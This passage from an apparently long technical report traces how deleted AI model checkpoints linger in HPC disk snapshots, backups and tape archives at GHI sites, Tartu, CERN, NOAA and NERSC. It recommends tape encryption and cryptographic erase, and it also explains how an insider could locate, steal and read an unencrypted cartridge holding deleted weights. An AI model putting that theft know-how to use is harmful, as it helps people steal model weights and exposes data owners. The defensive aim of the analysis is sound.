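| What happens | GHI's term | Storage Scale's term |
|---|---|---|
| The software copies a file to tape and keeps the data on disk | Migration | Pre-migration |
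| The software frees the disk space and keeps the tape copy | Purge | Punching a hole |

Purging in GHI is therefore what Lustre calls release. But in IBM's *User-provided program for managing external pools*, the `PURGE` command deletes a file from both disk and external storage. A team that asks its centre to "purge" old checkpoints could lose them entirely or keep them all on tape, depending on which manual the administrator follows. Asking the centre to delete the files from disk, tape and backups is clearer.

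GHI releases files when the disks fill to a set level, and the HPSS Collaboration recommends starting with the largest files. Checkpoints would usually be among the first released.

When a user deletes a file, garbage collection later removes it from HPSS unless Storage Scale or a valid backup still refers to it. A GHI backup copies any files that are not yet in HPSS there, then saves the file system's metadata. A backup can therefore put a checkpoint on tape even if no migration rule had selected it.

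Suppose a team saves a checkpoint on 6 March 2026 and deletes it on 10 March. If the centre made a backup on 8 March and keeps backups for 90 days, garbage collection can't remove the checkpoint before 6 June. NERSC told users of its experimental GHI system that deleting a file from disk would also delete it from the tape archive, but a backup can delay the deletion from tape by months.

Small files can stay even longer because GHI combines them into larger "aggregates". A deleted file presumably stays in its aggregate until the software rewrites the aggregate or every file in it has been deleted. This could affect checkpoints, which may consist of thousands of files.

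Administrators can restore a backup to a separate, read-only file system and retrieve files from it without affecting the original, so a team watching only its own directory would not notice. The copies may also have different administrators from the original files. HPSS Collaboration's *HPSS for IBM Storage Scale* describes a single HPSS system near Munich that manages data from eleven Storage Scale clusters.

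Version 4.3 makes it easier to reverse a deletion. The HPSS Collaboration's *GHI Admin Guide* (2026) lists a new undelete tool and another that outputs garbage-collection records. Administrators could probably use the second tool to check whether a deleted checkpoint is still waiting for removal.

### Tartu's rules for backups

The University of Tartu in Estonia uses tape with its Storage Scale system to hold both backups and migrated files, according to *Files, tape-migration and archival* from UTHPC, the university's computing centre. The backups are physically separate from the migrated files.

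For backups, the rules are:

- The centre keeps up to three versions of a file, the current one and two older ones.
- When a fourth version reaches tape, the oldest begins to expire. The centre deletes it 30 days later.
- If a user deletes the file from disk, the next backup run notices this and the tape copies begin to expire. This usually takes 60 days.

Suppose a job saves a checkpoint as `latest.pt` at noon every day from Monday, 2 March, to Friday, 6 March 2026, overwriting the previous one. A backup runs every night, and the user deletes the file on Saturday. The table gives the date the tape system removes each version from its catalogue. The data may stay on the tape longer.

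| Version saved | What starts its expiry at Tartu | Forgotten under Tartu's description | Forgotten under Storage Protect's usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The fourth version reaches tape on 5 March | 4 April | 5 March |
| 3 March | The fifth version reaches tape on 6 March | 5 April | 6 March |
| 4 March | The backup run notices the deletion on 7 March | 6 May | 4 April |
| 5 March | The same | 6 May | 5 April |
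| 6 March | The same | 6 May | 6 May |

The last column is included because Tartu's description may be simplified. The centre appears to use Storage Protect, which normally deletes surplus versions at its next clean-up. Storage Protect counts the 30 days for other old versions from the day a newer one replaced them, and applies the 60 days only to the last version of a deleted file. The third column also assumes that the 60 days apply to all three remaining versions, which UTHPC doesn't specify. Both methods keep the newest checkpoint, usually the most valuable to a thief, until 6 May.

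The difference is larger for a long run. If the job overwrites `latest.pt` every day for months, Storage Protect's usual method keeps three versions on tape. Under Tartu's description, it would keep 33, of which 30 are expiring. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 105 GB checkpoints, three versions take up 315 GB and 33 take up about 3.5 TB.

The number of copies on tape also depends on how the job names its files. If it gives each day's checkpoint a new name and deletes the previous day's, every checkpoint becomes a separate deleted file and stays on tape for the full 60 days. The tape would then hold about 60 deleted checkpoints, or 6.3 TB. A team can leave fewer copies by reusing one name.

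### Migrated files at Tartu

Tartu's administrators migrate files only when the disks are nearly full, and only files larger than 1 GB that nobody has accessed for more than 365 days. Users can also ask for a migration, which saves money because tape costs €30 per terabyte a year and disk costs €80. A checkpoint that a job overwrites every day would never meet the age condition. Many split checkpoints wouldn't meet the size condition. For example, if training software divides a 105 GB checkpoint into 1,000 equal files, each is only 105 MB.

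Before migrating a file, the centre requires a backup and then makes a second tape copy. Three complete copies exist briefly, until the software cuts the one on disk to its first 96 MB. Users can spot a migrated file because `ls` shows its full size while `du` shows only 96 MB.

Deleting the stub starts a separate expiry for each tape copy. The migrated copy starts to expire immediately, and the backup starts at the next backup run. UTHPC describes the two processes as otherwise almost identical, so both copies probably last about 60 days. If a user deleted a migrated checkpoint on 1 June 2027, both copies would drop out of the catalogue around 31 July.

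### Comparing the disk and tape catalogues

At many other sites, nothing tells Storage Protect that a user has deleted a migrated file. Administrators have to run a comparison, which IBM calls reconciliation. Haustein and Müller-Wicke describe how it works:

1. Storage Scale's policy engine lists all migrated files on the disk side.
2. A script gets the corresponding list from the Storage Protect server.
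3. If a file is only on the server's list, the script marks the tape copy for expiry.
4. If a file is only on the disk side's list, the script reports a stub without data.
5. After a set delay, 7 days by default, the server deletes the expired copies.

By default, the software runs this comparison every 24 hours. But a common installation setting on Storage Scale turns off the program that starts it, so administrators have to run or schedule it themselves. The comparison can take a long time on a large file system. For archives whose files rarely change, Haustein and Müller-Wicke suggest running it monthly, quarterly or yearly.

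For a checkpoint deleted on 3 April 2026, the delays add up as follows:

| How often the site compares the lists | Next comparison | Catalogue forgets the tape copy |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 4 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| On the first day of each month | 1 May 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| On the first day of each quarter | 1 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| On 1 January each year | 1 January 2027 | 8 January 2027 |
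| Never | None | Never |

A team can't work out the date from the 7-day setting alone and has to ask when the last comparison ran. Sites can also configure the software to act on each deletion immediately, and Tartu may do this.

The server also waits for the comparison before it marks the old version of an overwritten file as expired. In an example from Haustein and Müller-Wicke, the software migrated three versions of one file, on 3, 8 and 17 November 2017. The server marked the first version as expired only on 17 November, almost nine days after the second had reached tape.

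Until the server deletes an expired copy, an administrator can bring the file back with the command `dsmmigundelete`. The command creates a new stub, and the next program that reads the file recalls the weights. The file gets the parent directory's access settings instead of its original access control list, so a checkpoint that only two people could read might come back readable by a whole project.

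### Deleting a migrated file that is in a snapshot

If a snapshot includes a migrated checkpoint, deleting the checkpoint brings its weights back from tape to disk. The snapshot must preserve the file's contents, but the disk holds only a stub, so Storage Scale recalls the data into the snapshot before removing the file. According to Haustein and Müller-Wicke, this can happen whether the site took the snapshot before or after the migration.

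A user who deletes a 14 TB checkpoint to free up space may therefore fill another 14 TB of disk. At Tartu's recall speed of about 15 TB a day, the transfer would take more than 22 hours. The weights then stay on this faster storage until the last snapshot containing the checkpoint is deleted, even if the tape copy expires first.

Haustein and Müller-Wicke recommend deleting all snapshots before deleting migrated files, because deleting many files while snapshots still exist can cause a large number of recalls. This is still a concern in 2026, as the HPSS Collaboration's latest GHI guide has a section on limiting such recalls.

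Failed recalls can cause two different problems:

- **The data disappear too early.** IBM's *Data loss when HSM recall to GPFS snapshot fails* describes an old fault in which the recall failed and the next comparison then deleted the tape copy. The snapshot was left with a corrupted stub, and nobody could recover the file from it.
- **The file stays on disk.** In another case that IBM investigated, failed recalls left deleted files in a "to-be-deleted" state. Users saw no files, and the administrators had deleted the snapshots as well, but the quota report still showed space in use.

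A quota that doesn't fall after a deletion is thus worth investigating, even when the directory and the list of snapshots are both empty.

### Checkpoints on IBM's Vela cluster

IBM has used Storage Scale with object storage to train its own AI models. Its Vela cluster, which came online in 2022, runs on virtual machines in IBM's public cloud. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes Vela's storage as a 140 TB Storage Scale file system in front of a much larger object store.

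A checkpoint took the following path:

1. The training job wrote it to Storage Scale, at up to 15 GB/s for the whole file system. Writing directly to the object store had reached only 5 GB/s.
2. AFM, the same part of Storage Scale that can make writable copies of snapshots, sent it to a bucket in the background while training continued.
3. When the file system was full, AFM evicted the data and metadata that nobody had used recently.

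Eviction removed a checkpoint only from the disks. The bucket kept its copy, and AFM fetched the data again if a program opened the file. Nothing else in this path removed a checkpoint, so old ones would accumulate in the bucket until somebody deleted them or set an expiry rule. AFM can pass deletions on to a bucket, depending on how administrators configure it.

IBM saved checkpoints every few hours and chose the interval with Young's formula:

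interval = √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × average time between failures)

IBM trained one of the models, the 20-billion-parameter Granite-20B-code, on 768 GPUs for 46 days. At 14 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint would be 280 GB and take about 19 seconds to save at 15 GB/s. About 2 percent of Vela's machines crashed each month, or roughly one every 16 days among the 96 that this job used. With these figures, the formula gives a checkpoint interval of about two hours. At the object store's 5 GB/s, the interval would be nearly three and a half hours. Faster storage therefore leads to more checkpoints, and more old copies if nobody deletes them.

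At one checkpoint every two hours, the run would have produced 552 checkpoints totalling about 155 TB. This is slightly more than the file system could hold, so AFM would have had to evict some of them even if nobody else had used the cluster. All 552 could still have been in the bucket when training ended.

IBM later let users set up file system volumes backed by buckets without an administrator, according to SNIA's *Storage for AI in Public Clouds*, the abstract of a September 2025 talk about Vela. This is convenient for researchers, but it may leave each of them to decide who can read a bucket and when to delete its old checkpoints.

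## Deleted files on tape in HPSS and at CERN

An archive can remove a deleted checkpoint from its catalogue within days, but the weights stay on the tape until new data overwrite them or somebody destroys the cartridge. Archives normally overwrite a tape only after emptying it completely, and many centres rarely do that.

### Why a tape can't free a single file

A disk can reuse a deleted file's space because it can write there without disturbing the files around it. A tape drive writes files one after another and leaves an end-of-data mark after the last one, where the next file will go. An 18 TB LTO-9 cartridge contains about a kilometre of tape. To fill it, the drive runs along the tape 280 times, recording 32 tracks on each pass.

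Deleting a file from a tape archive changes only the catalogue, the database that records where each file is. If the archive instead wrote a new file over a deleted checkpoint in the middle of a tape, the drive would put a new end-of-data mark right after that file. Drives normally do not read past this mark, so the archive would lose every later file on the tape. To get the space back, administrators first repack the tape, which copies the files that have not been deleted to another tape. They then reclaim the original tape so that the archive can write to it again from the beginning.

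### From deletion to reclaiming in HPSS

In HPSS, what first happens to a deleted file depends on whether trashcans are turned on. The HPSS Collaboration's *HPSS Management Guide* (2024) says that they are off by default and that deleted files are then lost immediately and permanently. That is true for users, who have no command to recover a file, but the data are still on the tape, and an administrator with an older backup of the catalogue might be able to find them.

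If a site turns trashcans on, HPSS moves a deleted file to a `.Trash` directory, usually in the user's home directory, and adds an identifying number to its name. The file stays there for 10 days unless the site sets another period. A user who wants it gone sooner has to delete it again from `.Trash`. If an administrator sets the number of clean-up threads to zero, deleted files still go to the trash, but HPSS never removes them automatically.

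Once the file has left the catalogue, its data go through these stages:

1. The space becomes inactive, and the tape holds less live data than before. Nothing on the tape itself changes.
2. An administrator starts the repack program, either with a list of tapes or with rules for choosing them. Under the rules, HPSS considers only tapes that are full or read-only, not those it is still filling.
3. Repack copies the live files to other tapes and skips the deleted ones. HPSS then marks the old tape as empty but doesn't yet use it for new files.
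4. An administrator starts the reclaim program, which makes the tape available again.
5. HPSS eventually picks the tape for new files and writes over the old data from the beginning.

Repack can also preserve deleted data. Like GHI, HPSS combines small files into aggregates, and removing deleted files from the aggregates on a sparse tape can make repacking two to three times slower. Administrators can skip this step, but the deleted files then move to the new tape with the rest of their aggregate, and the old tape still has a copy.

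### What reclaiming does to the old data

Reclaiming in HPSS doesn't overwrite the tape. According to the management guide, the program deletes the catalogue's record of the empty tape and creates a new record with the same settings and a new identifier, so that nothing in HPSS still refers to the old contents. IBM's *Chapter 16. management tools*, from the manual for the older version 7.3, describes reclaim as re-initializing the tape, which could include writing a new label, though a label would take up only the very beginning of the tape.

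It can take a long time for new data to overwrite a reclaimed tape. By default, HPSS gives all new tape records the same priority and fills the tape with the oldest record first. Reclaiming creates a new record, so a reclaimed tape presumably goes to the back of the queue. If a site has 500 blank tapes ahead of it and fills 10 a day, the deleted checkpoint stays intact for another 50 days.

Even writing a new label on a tape, though, normally stops an ordinary drive from reading the old files, because the end-of-data mark then comes right after the label. IBM's Storage Protect has a setting, `RELABELSCRATCH`, that rewrites the label as soon as a tape returns to the pool of blank tapes. IBM intended it for virtual tape libraries, which are disk systems that imitate tape, and it is off by default.

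### A deleted checkpoint on an 18 TB tape

Suppose a full LTO-9 tape holds a 14 TB checkpoint and 4 TB of other users' files, and the team deletes the checkpoint. Live files now fill 4/18, or about 22 percent, of the tape. HPSS selects a tape for repacking if this share is below a threshold that the administrator enters:

| Threshold | Live data must be below | Does HPSS select this tape? |
|---|---|---|
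| 10 percent | 1.8 TB | No |
| 20 percent | 3.6 TB | No |
| 25 percent | 4.5 TB | Yes |
| 50 percent | 9 TB | Yes |
| 100 percent | No limit | Yes, if it meets the other rules |

At a threshold of 20 percent, the checkpoint stays until the other users have deleted more than 400 GB of their files, which might never happen. IBM's Storage Protect also has a threshold, but it measures the space that reclaiming would free. By that measure the same tape is at 78 percent, so it is selected at a setting of 60 but not at 80. Interpreting a centre's threshold therefore requires knowing which of the two it measures.

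A checkpoint spread over many tapes is harder to remove. If HPSS had put 1 TB of it on each of 14 full tapes, every tape would still hold 94 percent live data after the deletion, and no ordinary threshold would select any of them.

Copying the 4 TB of live files takes nearly three hours at the drive's full speed of 400 MB/s, and HPSS needs a second drive to write them. Whether the checkpoint survives after the tape is reclaimed depends on the order of the files. If the checkpoint came first on the tape, the next new file begins to overwrite it. If the other users' files came first, the first 4 TB of new data overwrite only those, and all 14 TB of the checkpoint remain on the tape. An ordinary drive would no longer read the checkpoint, because it lies beyond the end-of-data mark, but a specialist with modified equipment might be able to.

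### Waiting for the next tape generation

Many archives choose tapes for repacking by age instead of by empty space. In *Identifying repack candidate tapes*, a thread on the user forum for CERN's tape software, an administrator named Eric asked how to find tapes with many deleted files. Richard replied for the developers that they more often repack an older generation of tapes that is being phased out.

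New LTO generations have recently come about four years apart, and a centre can skip some. Slides from BNL, the Brookhaven laboratory, list the tapes it moved to LTO-8 in 2025:

| Experiment | LTO-5 tapes | LTO-6 tapes |
|---|---|---|
| US ATLAS | None listed | 3,900 |
| PHENIX | 4,700 | 2,025 |
| STAR | 8,850 | None listed |

LTO-5 went on sale in 2010. If Brookhaven had not repacked these tapes earlier, a file deleted in 2011 could have stayed on one of them for 14 years.

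Repacking everything more often would take a lot of drive time. Brookhaven also estimated how long it would take to move 600 PB from HPSS to CERN's software, though it has not decided to do so. One drive reading 300 MB/s would need 63 years, or 95 with overhead, and 20 drives working full time would need nearly five years. Afonso (2024) argued in *Challenges of repack in the era of the high-capacity tape cartridge* that CERN must now repack much more aggressively than before and keep this work separate from the experiments' reading and writing.

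As at CEA, moving to a new tape generation doesn't overwrite the old tapes. HPSS administrators mark them as retired, which stops HPSS from writing to them or reclaiming them. After repacking, another program removes the empty tapes from the catalogue. The deleted checkpoint is then still on a cartridge that HPSS no longer tracks, so a careful centre keeps its own list of these cartridges until it erases or destroys them.

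### CERN's recycle bin

The CERN Tape Archive (CTA) works behind EOS, the disk system that physicists use. When a user deletes a file with `eos rm`, the name disappears from EOS, and CTA moves its own records of the file to a recycle bin. According to CERN's *Deletion and Garbage Collection*, reclaiming the tape is the only way to remove a file permanently. Unlike HPSS, which has a 10-day limit, the bin has no time limit, so a file stays there until its tape is reclaimed.

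CERN keeps the bin because files are sometimes deleted by accident. Leduc (2024), in *Restoring deleted tape files in EOSCTA*, described deletions as rare in a tape archive and often the result of a mistake or a bug. CERN's *Recovering deleted files* (2024) adds that accidental mass deletions happen regularly, mostly on the experiments' side. It is reasonable for a physics laboratory with irreplaceable data to err on the side of keeping files, but an AI developer trying to get rid of old weights would want the archive to err on the side of deleting them.

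Operators can restore deleted files with `cta-restore-deleted-files`. CERN's *Restoring files in the recycle bin* describes it as a last resort that works whether a user, EOS or an operator deleted the file. The program puts the file's record back into both EOS and the tape catalogue. The example in CERN's *cta-restore-deleted-files* (2024) specifies only a tape name, which would select every deleted file on that tape. Like Robinhood's `rbh-undelete`, the program could therefore bring back checkpoints that their owners had deleted on purpose.

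The bin also lists each file's former path, owner, size and time of deletion. After a repack, it lists the old copies of files still in use, as the sample output in CERN's *Recycle bin* shows. If a team deletes a checkpoint soon after CTA repacks it, operators have to reclaim both the old tape and the new one.

A tape that is ready for reclaiming can still look full in CTA's statistics. Eric had a 12 TB tape whose 1,665 files were all in the recycle bin, but CTA still reported it as full, with 11.6 TB of data. Deleting files doesn't immediately update these figures. CERN runs a script about once a day to correct them, which Eric hadn't known about. A site that doesn't run the script can't find such tapes by looking for empty space.

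In *Reclaim tape space in CTA*, an administrator named George asked whether reclaiming alone was enough to free the space. Vladimir advised repacking first, because a repack takes about a second on an empty tape and reveals any live files on a tape that isn't empty. None of these CERN pages describes reclaiming as overwriting the tape. Reclaiming clearly removes the records that the restore program needs, but the data may well stay on the tape until new files overwrite it.

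Anyone with a tape drive can check whether deleted files are still on a tape. In *Problem with HDR1 in tape label*, an administrator named Tim used `dd`, a standard Unix copying program, to read files directly from a tape that didn't match its catalogue. The reply suggested that the first four files were probably no longer in the catalogue but were still on the tape.

### Dark data

CERN uses the term "dark tape data" for files on tape that CTA's catalogue lists as current but that have no name in EOS. They can arise during deletion, because EOS removes its own record of a file before it asks CTA to delete the tape copy. If CTA then fails, EOS ignores the error and the file stays on tape. CERN prefers this order because the reverse could leave users believing that a lost file was still safe.

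CERN considers this a temporary problem that it can fix later by comparing the two catalogues. Until someone does that, the checkpoint isn't in the recycle bin, and a repack would presumably copy it to a new tape along with the live files.

A file can also be written to tape without entering a catalogue. *Two copy archival reporting intermittently failing*, a fault report for CTA version 5.11, describes a tape server that hit an error while reporting finished files. The server kept writing files to the tape but stopped reporting them, so a single error could turn everything it wrote in that session into dark data.

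If a checkpoint was among those files, the archive would probably write it again to another tape. The team would later see and delete only the second copy. A search of the catalogue can't find the first one, and a repack would leave it behind. Somebody would have to read the tape and compare its contents with the catalogue to find it. New files might overwrite it if the next session starts right after the last file in the catalogue.

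### NOAA's retention pools

NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, sorts the files in its HPSS archive by how long it will keep them. The archive, in Fairmont, West Virginia, has room for 430 PB. Users choose one of six pools, which keep files for one, two, three, four or five years or permanently, and each project's manager sets the longest period the project may use. Each pool has its own tapes.

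A file's expiry date is its creation date plus its pool's retention period. By the first day of the month after a file expires, NOAA lists it and e-mails its owner, and it deletes the file a month later. A checkpoint created on 10 March 2026 in the one-year pool would expire on 10 March 2027, appear on the list by 1 April and leave the catalogue on 1 May. In the five-year pool, it would leave the catalogue on 1 May 2031.

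Grouping files this way allows deletions to empty whole tapes. Suppose NOAA fills an 18 TB tape in the one-year pool between 2 and 20 March 2026. All the files on it expire in March 2027, and NOAA deletes them on 1 May. The tape can then be reclaimed without repacking. If it also held 4 TB of permanent files, deleting the expired files would never empty it, and whether it was repacked would depend on the repack threshold.

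The pools help less if a team wants its weights gone early. If a user deletes the checkpoint in June 2026, the data stays on the tape until the other files expire, unless NOAA repacks the tape sooner. The team still knows roughly when the tape will be empty, which few archives can offer, but tapes in the permanent pool have no such date.

HPSS can't move a file from one pool's tapes to another's. A user who chose the wrong pool has to copy the file and delete the original, but the original's data stay on the first tape. Every user of the archive can read NOAA's list of expired files, which also gives each file's owner and full path.

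NOAA tells users that it keeps only one copy of each file and can't recover deleted data. It does try to recover files from damaged tapes. If its staff and the manufacturer fail, a user can pay an outside company to try, and NOAA arranges the shipping. That company would also receive everything else on the cartridge, including any deleted checkpoints from other teams.

### Second copies and shelved tapes

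Archives often write important files to two tapes, so that one damaged cartridge doesn't destroy the only copy. Deleting the file removes both copies from the catalogue. Because each copy shares its tape with different files, one tape may be nearly empty and soon repacked while the other stays full for years. The weights remain on at least one tape until the archive has written new data over both copies.

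Like Phobos, HPSS can instead split a file over several tapes and add error-correction data, called parity. In *High Performance Storage System*, Gerry (2026), an IBM consultant, recommends groups of five tapes with one tape's worth of parity. This needs a quarter as much extra tape as a second copy. A 14 TB checkpoint would take up 3.5 TB on each cartridge, made up of 2.8 TB of checkpoint data and 0.7 TB of parity. A thief would need four of the five cartridges to rebuild the checkpoint.

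Deleted files also stay on such a group longer, because HPSS repacks and reclaims its five tapes together. A group of LTO-9 cartridges holds 72 TB of files. If a team deletes a 14 TB checkpoint from a full group, 81 percent of its data is still live, compared with 22 percent for the single tape.

The Oak Ridge centre now backs up everything in its archive to tape. OLCF's *Goodbye HPSS, Hello Kronos* (2024) describes the archive, Kronos, as a 134 PB system based on Storage Scale, with the tape copies kept for disaster recovery. A user who deletes a checkpoint from Kronos probably can't tell when the tape copy will be overwritten.

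Centres can also take tapes out of the robotic library and put them on a shelf or in a vault. HPSS still lists the files on a shelved tape, but an operator has to bring the tape back before anyone can read them. Repack skips shelved tapes unless the administrator ticks a box to include them, so a deleted checkpoint on a shelved tape can easily outlast several rounds of repacking. Theft from a shelf is also harder to notice. If the only interesting file on the tape is a deleted one, nobody will ask for the tape, and its absence may go unnoticed until the next inventory.

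### Reading a stolen cartridge

A tape cartridge holds terabytes and fits in a coat pocket, so a thief can take the data without sending it over a monitored network. Reading an unencrypted cartridge requires a compatible drive, which anyone can buy for several thousand dollars, and takes about ten hours for 14 TB.

Finding the right cartridge among thousands may be harder, but HPSS can help an insider. According to NOAA's instructions, the command `hsi ls -V` prints the label of the tape that holds a file and the file's position on it. An insider who ran it before the file was deleted would know which cartridge to take, unless someone had repacked the tape since.

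How easily the thief can then pick out the checkpoint depends on the tape's format:

| Format | What the cartridge contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| HPSS | A label that identifies the tape as HPSS, then the files' data | File names and positions, which are in HPSS's database |
| CTA | A short label before each file | The file's path, which is in the catalogues |
| LTFS, as on Kronos's backup tapes | The data and an index with file names | Nothing, if the index still lists the file |

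Missing file names are only a moderate obstacle. Common checkpoint formats begin with a list of the model's layers, so a competent thief could probably recognize the files and put them in order. If the user packed the files with HTAR, HPSS's archiving tool, the package also contains their names. On LTFS tapes, deleting a file removes it from the newest index, but older indexes usually remain on the tape, and free software can revert to them.

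### Tape-drive encryption

Encryption in the drive is the best protection against such a theft. Since the fourth generation, released in 2007, LTO drives have been able to encrypt data with AES-256 as they write, with almost no loss of speed. The drive gets the key from the archive software or a key server and doesn't store it on the cartridge in readable form, so a thief can't read a stolen cartridge without also getting the key.

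Many sites may not encrypt their tapes. CTA has a field for the name of each tape's encryption key, and it was blank in Eric's listing, so that tape was probably unencrypted. HPSS version 12.1, which the HPSS Collaboration released on 15 July 2026, adds optional encryption, but only for data crossing the network. According to its *Details and Features*, this encryption doesn't yet work with GHI or with HSI and HTAR, the tools NOAA's users rely on. The data reach the tape unencrypted unless the drive or the user encrypts them.

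If each tape has its own key, a centre could also remove the checkpoint in the example quickly by repacking the 4 TB of live files and then destroying the tape's key, a form of cryptographic erase. This avoids overwriting all 18 TB, which would take more than 12 hours. If many tapes share a key, the centre would have to repack all of them first. A team that doesn't want to depend on the centre can encrypt its checkpoints before archiving them. Destroying its own key then makes every tape copy unreadable, including shelved and dark ones.

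### Erasing and destroying tapes

A drive can erase a tape by overwriting it to the end, which takes hours and works only while the centre still has a compatible drive. A degausser is much faster and needs no drive, because it exposes the whole cartridge to a strong magnetic field. The field also erases the guide tracks that the manufacturer recorded for positioning the heads, which makes an LTO cartridge unusable. The degausser has to be strong enough for the type of tape, because newer tapes resist magnetic fields better than old ones.

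Either method destroys the live files too, so administrators have to repack the tape first. A centre might reasonably refuse to give up drive time and a good cartridge to destroy a single deleted checkpoint. Destruction makes more sense for tapes that are already being retired.

Shredding leaves pieces that anyone can inspect, but shredding a whole system's drives or tapes takes time. OLCF's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) reports on hard drives, not tapes. Staff working alone had taken nine months on an earlier job. With an outside company working on site, the laboratory destroyed twice as many drives in under two months, and it then planned to buy its own shredder. Each drive or cartridge remains readable and needs guarding until it is shredded.

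When a tape is cut up, the size of the pieces matters less than the tape's density might suggest. Each centimetre of an LTO-9 tape holds about 170 MB, but that data is spread across thousands of separate tracks. To rebuild one cartridge from centimetre-long pieces, a thief would have to read fragments that no drive can load and fit more than 100,000 of them together.

When Oak Ridge closed its HPSS archive, it warned users that it would permanently delete whatever remained there after 31 January 2025. The notice, OLCF's *High Performance Storage System*, doesn't specify whether Oak Ridge would erase the tapes, destroy them or only shut down the catalogue. A team with old weights in that archive would need to ask what happened to the tapes.

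## How long each copy lasts at NERSC

NERSC runs most of the storage layers described so far at one site and publishes rules for each. If a user deletes a model from every disk directory, the last snapshot disappears about a week later. Any copy the user put in the tape archive stays until somebody deletes it.

Perlmutter's scratch is a Lustre file system without snapshots or backups. Home directories and projects' shared Community directories are on IBM Storage Scale and have snapshots. The archive runs HPSS. Compute nodes also have a little temporary storage, but according to NERSC's *File Systems overview*, Slurm clears it after each job.

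### A model deleted on 12 October 2026

Suppose a researcher named Ben trains a model with 8 billion parameters, a common size for open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights). A full checkpoint takes up 105 GB. In October 2026 he does the following:

1. On 1 October, training ends with nine checkpoints on scratch, or 945 GB.
2. On 2 October, he copies the final checkpoint to his project's Community directory. He also saves an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one task, in his home directory.
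3. On 5 October, he copies all nine checkpoints to the tape archive. They just fit into the 1 TB that a project gets there by default.
4. On 12 October at noon, he deletes everything he can see on disk.

The table assumes that NERSC takes its nightly snapshots just after midnight and removes each one exactly seven days later.

| Date | Scratch | Community | Home | Tape archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
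| 12 October, morning | Nine checkpoints | Final checkpoint, also in snapshots | Adapter, also in snapshots | Nine checkpoints |
| 12 October, afternoon | None | Final checkpoint in seven snapshots | Adapter in seven snapshots | Nine checkpoints |
| 16 October | None | Final checkpoint in three snapshots | Adapter in three snapshots | Nine checkpoints |
| 19 October | None | None | None | Nine checkpoints |
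| Any later date | None | None | None | Nine checkpoints, unless somebody deletes them |

"None" means that no file remains. Old blocks may still be on the drives.

If Ben searches for all his checkpoint files with `find`, he will miss the copies in the hidden `.snapshots` directories. According to NERSC's *Backups*, the snapshots are visible on login and data transfer nodes but not on compute nodes, so a job would not find them.

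### What fits in a home directory

A home directory has a quota of 40 GB, too little for one of Ben's checkpoints but enough for finished weights:

| Contents | Size of each | Number that fit in 40 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter with 42 million parameters, 2 bytes each | 84 MB | About 475 |
| Finished weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, 2 bytes each | 16 GB | 2 |
| Finished weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, compressed to 4 bits each | 35 GB | 1 |
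| Full checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model | 105 GB | None |

A thief who stole only the adapter would also need its base model. If that model is open-weight, anyone can download it, so the 84 MB adapter is the only secret part.

The quota doesn't limit how much data the snapshots hold. A user who filled a home directory with different files every day could have up to 280 GB in seven snapshots. In an example from NERSC's *File System Quotas*, a user deletes old files from a home directory and the reported usage drops at once from 36 to 17 GiB, although the snapshots would normally still hold most of the deleted files.

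### The home backups that NERSC stopped making

NERSC announced that automatic tape backups of home directories would end on 31 July 2025, and its current instructions describe only the snapshots. Its data management policy still lists the tape backups, made roughly monthly and kept for 6 months, but that wording is out of date.

Under the old arrangement, a monthly backup would have had about a one-in-three chance of copying Ben's adapter, because the file existed for 10 days. If a backup had run on 9 October 2026, the tape copy would have lasted until about 9 April 2027.

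The last automatic backups should have expired by the end of January 2026. But a 2019 version of NERSC's Appropriate Use Policy, since updated, allowed the centre to keep backup copies indefinitely. It also let users ask to exclude particular directories from backups. A team that kept sensitive adapters in home directories before August 2025 would have to ask NERSC whether any backup tapes remain.

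Some copies may last longer because NERSC ended the automatic backups. NERSC now tells users to back up important files to HPSS themselves, and those copies have no 6-month limit.

### The archived checkpoints

NERSC doesn't actively remove files from its tape archive and has no plans to. It has never deleted archived files for lack of space, and if it ever had to, it would try to notify the project's leader first. But it doesn't promise to keep files forever, and a project that needs a firm commitment has to arrange one.

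The archive may briefly hold two copies of each of Ben's checkpoints, one on disk and one on tape. According to NERSC's *The HPSS Archive System*, new files go to a disk cache that can hold many days' worth of data, and HPSS then copies them to tape automatically. *HPSS Best Practices* says this should happen within hours. Ben can check for the tape copy with `hsi ls -V` and remove the disk copy with `migrate -f -P`. The guide calls this purging, but the checkpoint stays on tape.

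To remove the archived checkpoints, Ben has to run `hsi rm`. If he packed them with HTAR, he also has to delete the separate index file, which lists the names of the packed files. The reported usage can take up to 24 hours to fall, according to NERSC's *HPSS Usage Charging and Data Sharing*.

The weights then remain on the tape until NERSC repacks and reuses it or destroys the cartridge. Balthaser and Hurlbert (2020), of NERSC, described replacing tapes every 3 to 4 years and copying the old ones to new media. If NERSC still does this, it would retire the cartridges with Ben's checkpoints by about 2030, though retiring them would not itself erase the weights.

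Forgotten checkpoints are unlikely to disappear by accident before then. When NERSC moved its archive between 2017 and 2019, it read 121 PB from 29,000 cartridges and lost 1,964 of 230 million files, or about one in 117,000.

### If the account closes and nobody deletes anything

Suppose instead that Ben leaves all his files in place and closes his account on 12 October. NERSC's *Account Policies* states that the centre deactivates the account immediately and deletes its password and login token. His copies then follow different rules:

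- **Scratch:** NERSC may delete the nine checkpoints from 19 October 2026, one week after deactivation.
- **Home:** the adapter stays on disk until 12 October 2027. According to the data management policy, NERSC also archives the home directory to tape.
- **Community:** the final checkpoint stays for as long as the project has an allocation, because the directory belongs to the project.
- **Tape archive:** the nine checkpoints have no removal date.

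Closing the account can therefore create a new copy, the archived home directory. The policy sets no clear expiry date for that copy. NERSC may have dropped the archiving step when it stopped the monthly backups, but the policy still includes it.

More often, an account ends because its project ends. NERSC grants computing time by allocation year, and the current one runs from 21 January 2026 to 19 January 2027, according to an award letter from NERSC (2025). If Ben's only project isn't renewed, the dates below apply. The dates for early 2028 assume that the 2028 allocation year begins on 19 January.

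| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Ben can still log in but can't submit jobs |
| 3 February 2027 | He can reach only the data transfer nodes and HPSS |
| 4 April 2027 | His account expires |
| 4 May 2027 | NERSC deactivates the account |
| 11 May 2027 | NERSC may delete his scratch files |
| 19 January 2028 | NERSC notifies the project's leader that it will archive the Community directory and then remove it from disk |
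| 18 February 2028 | The Community directory becomes read-only |
| 19 March 2028 | NERSC changes the directory's path |
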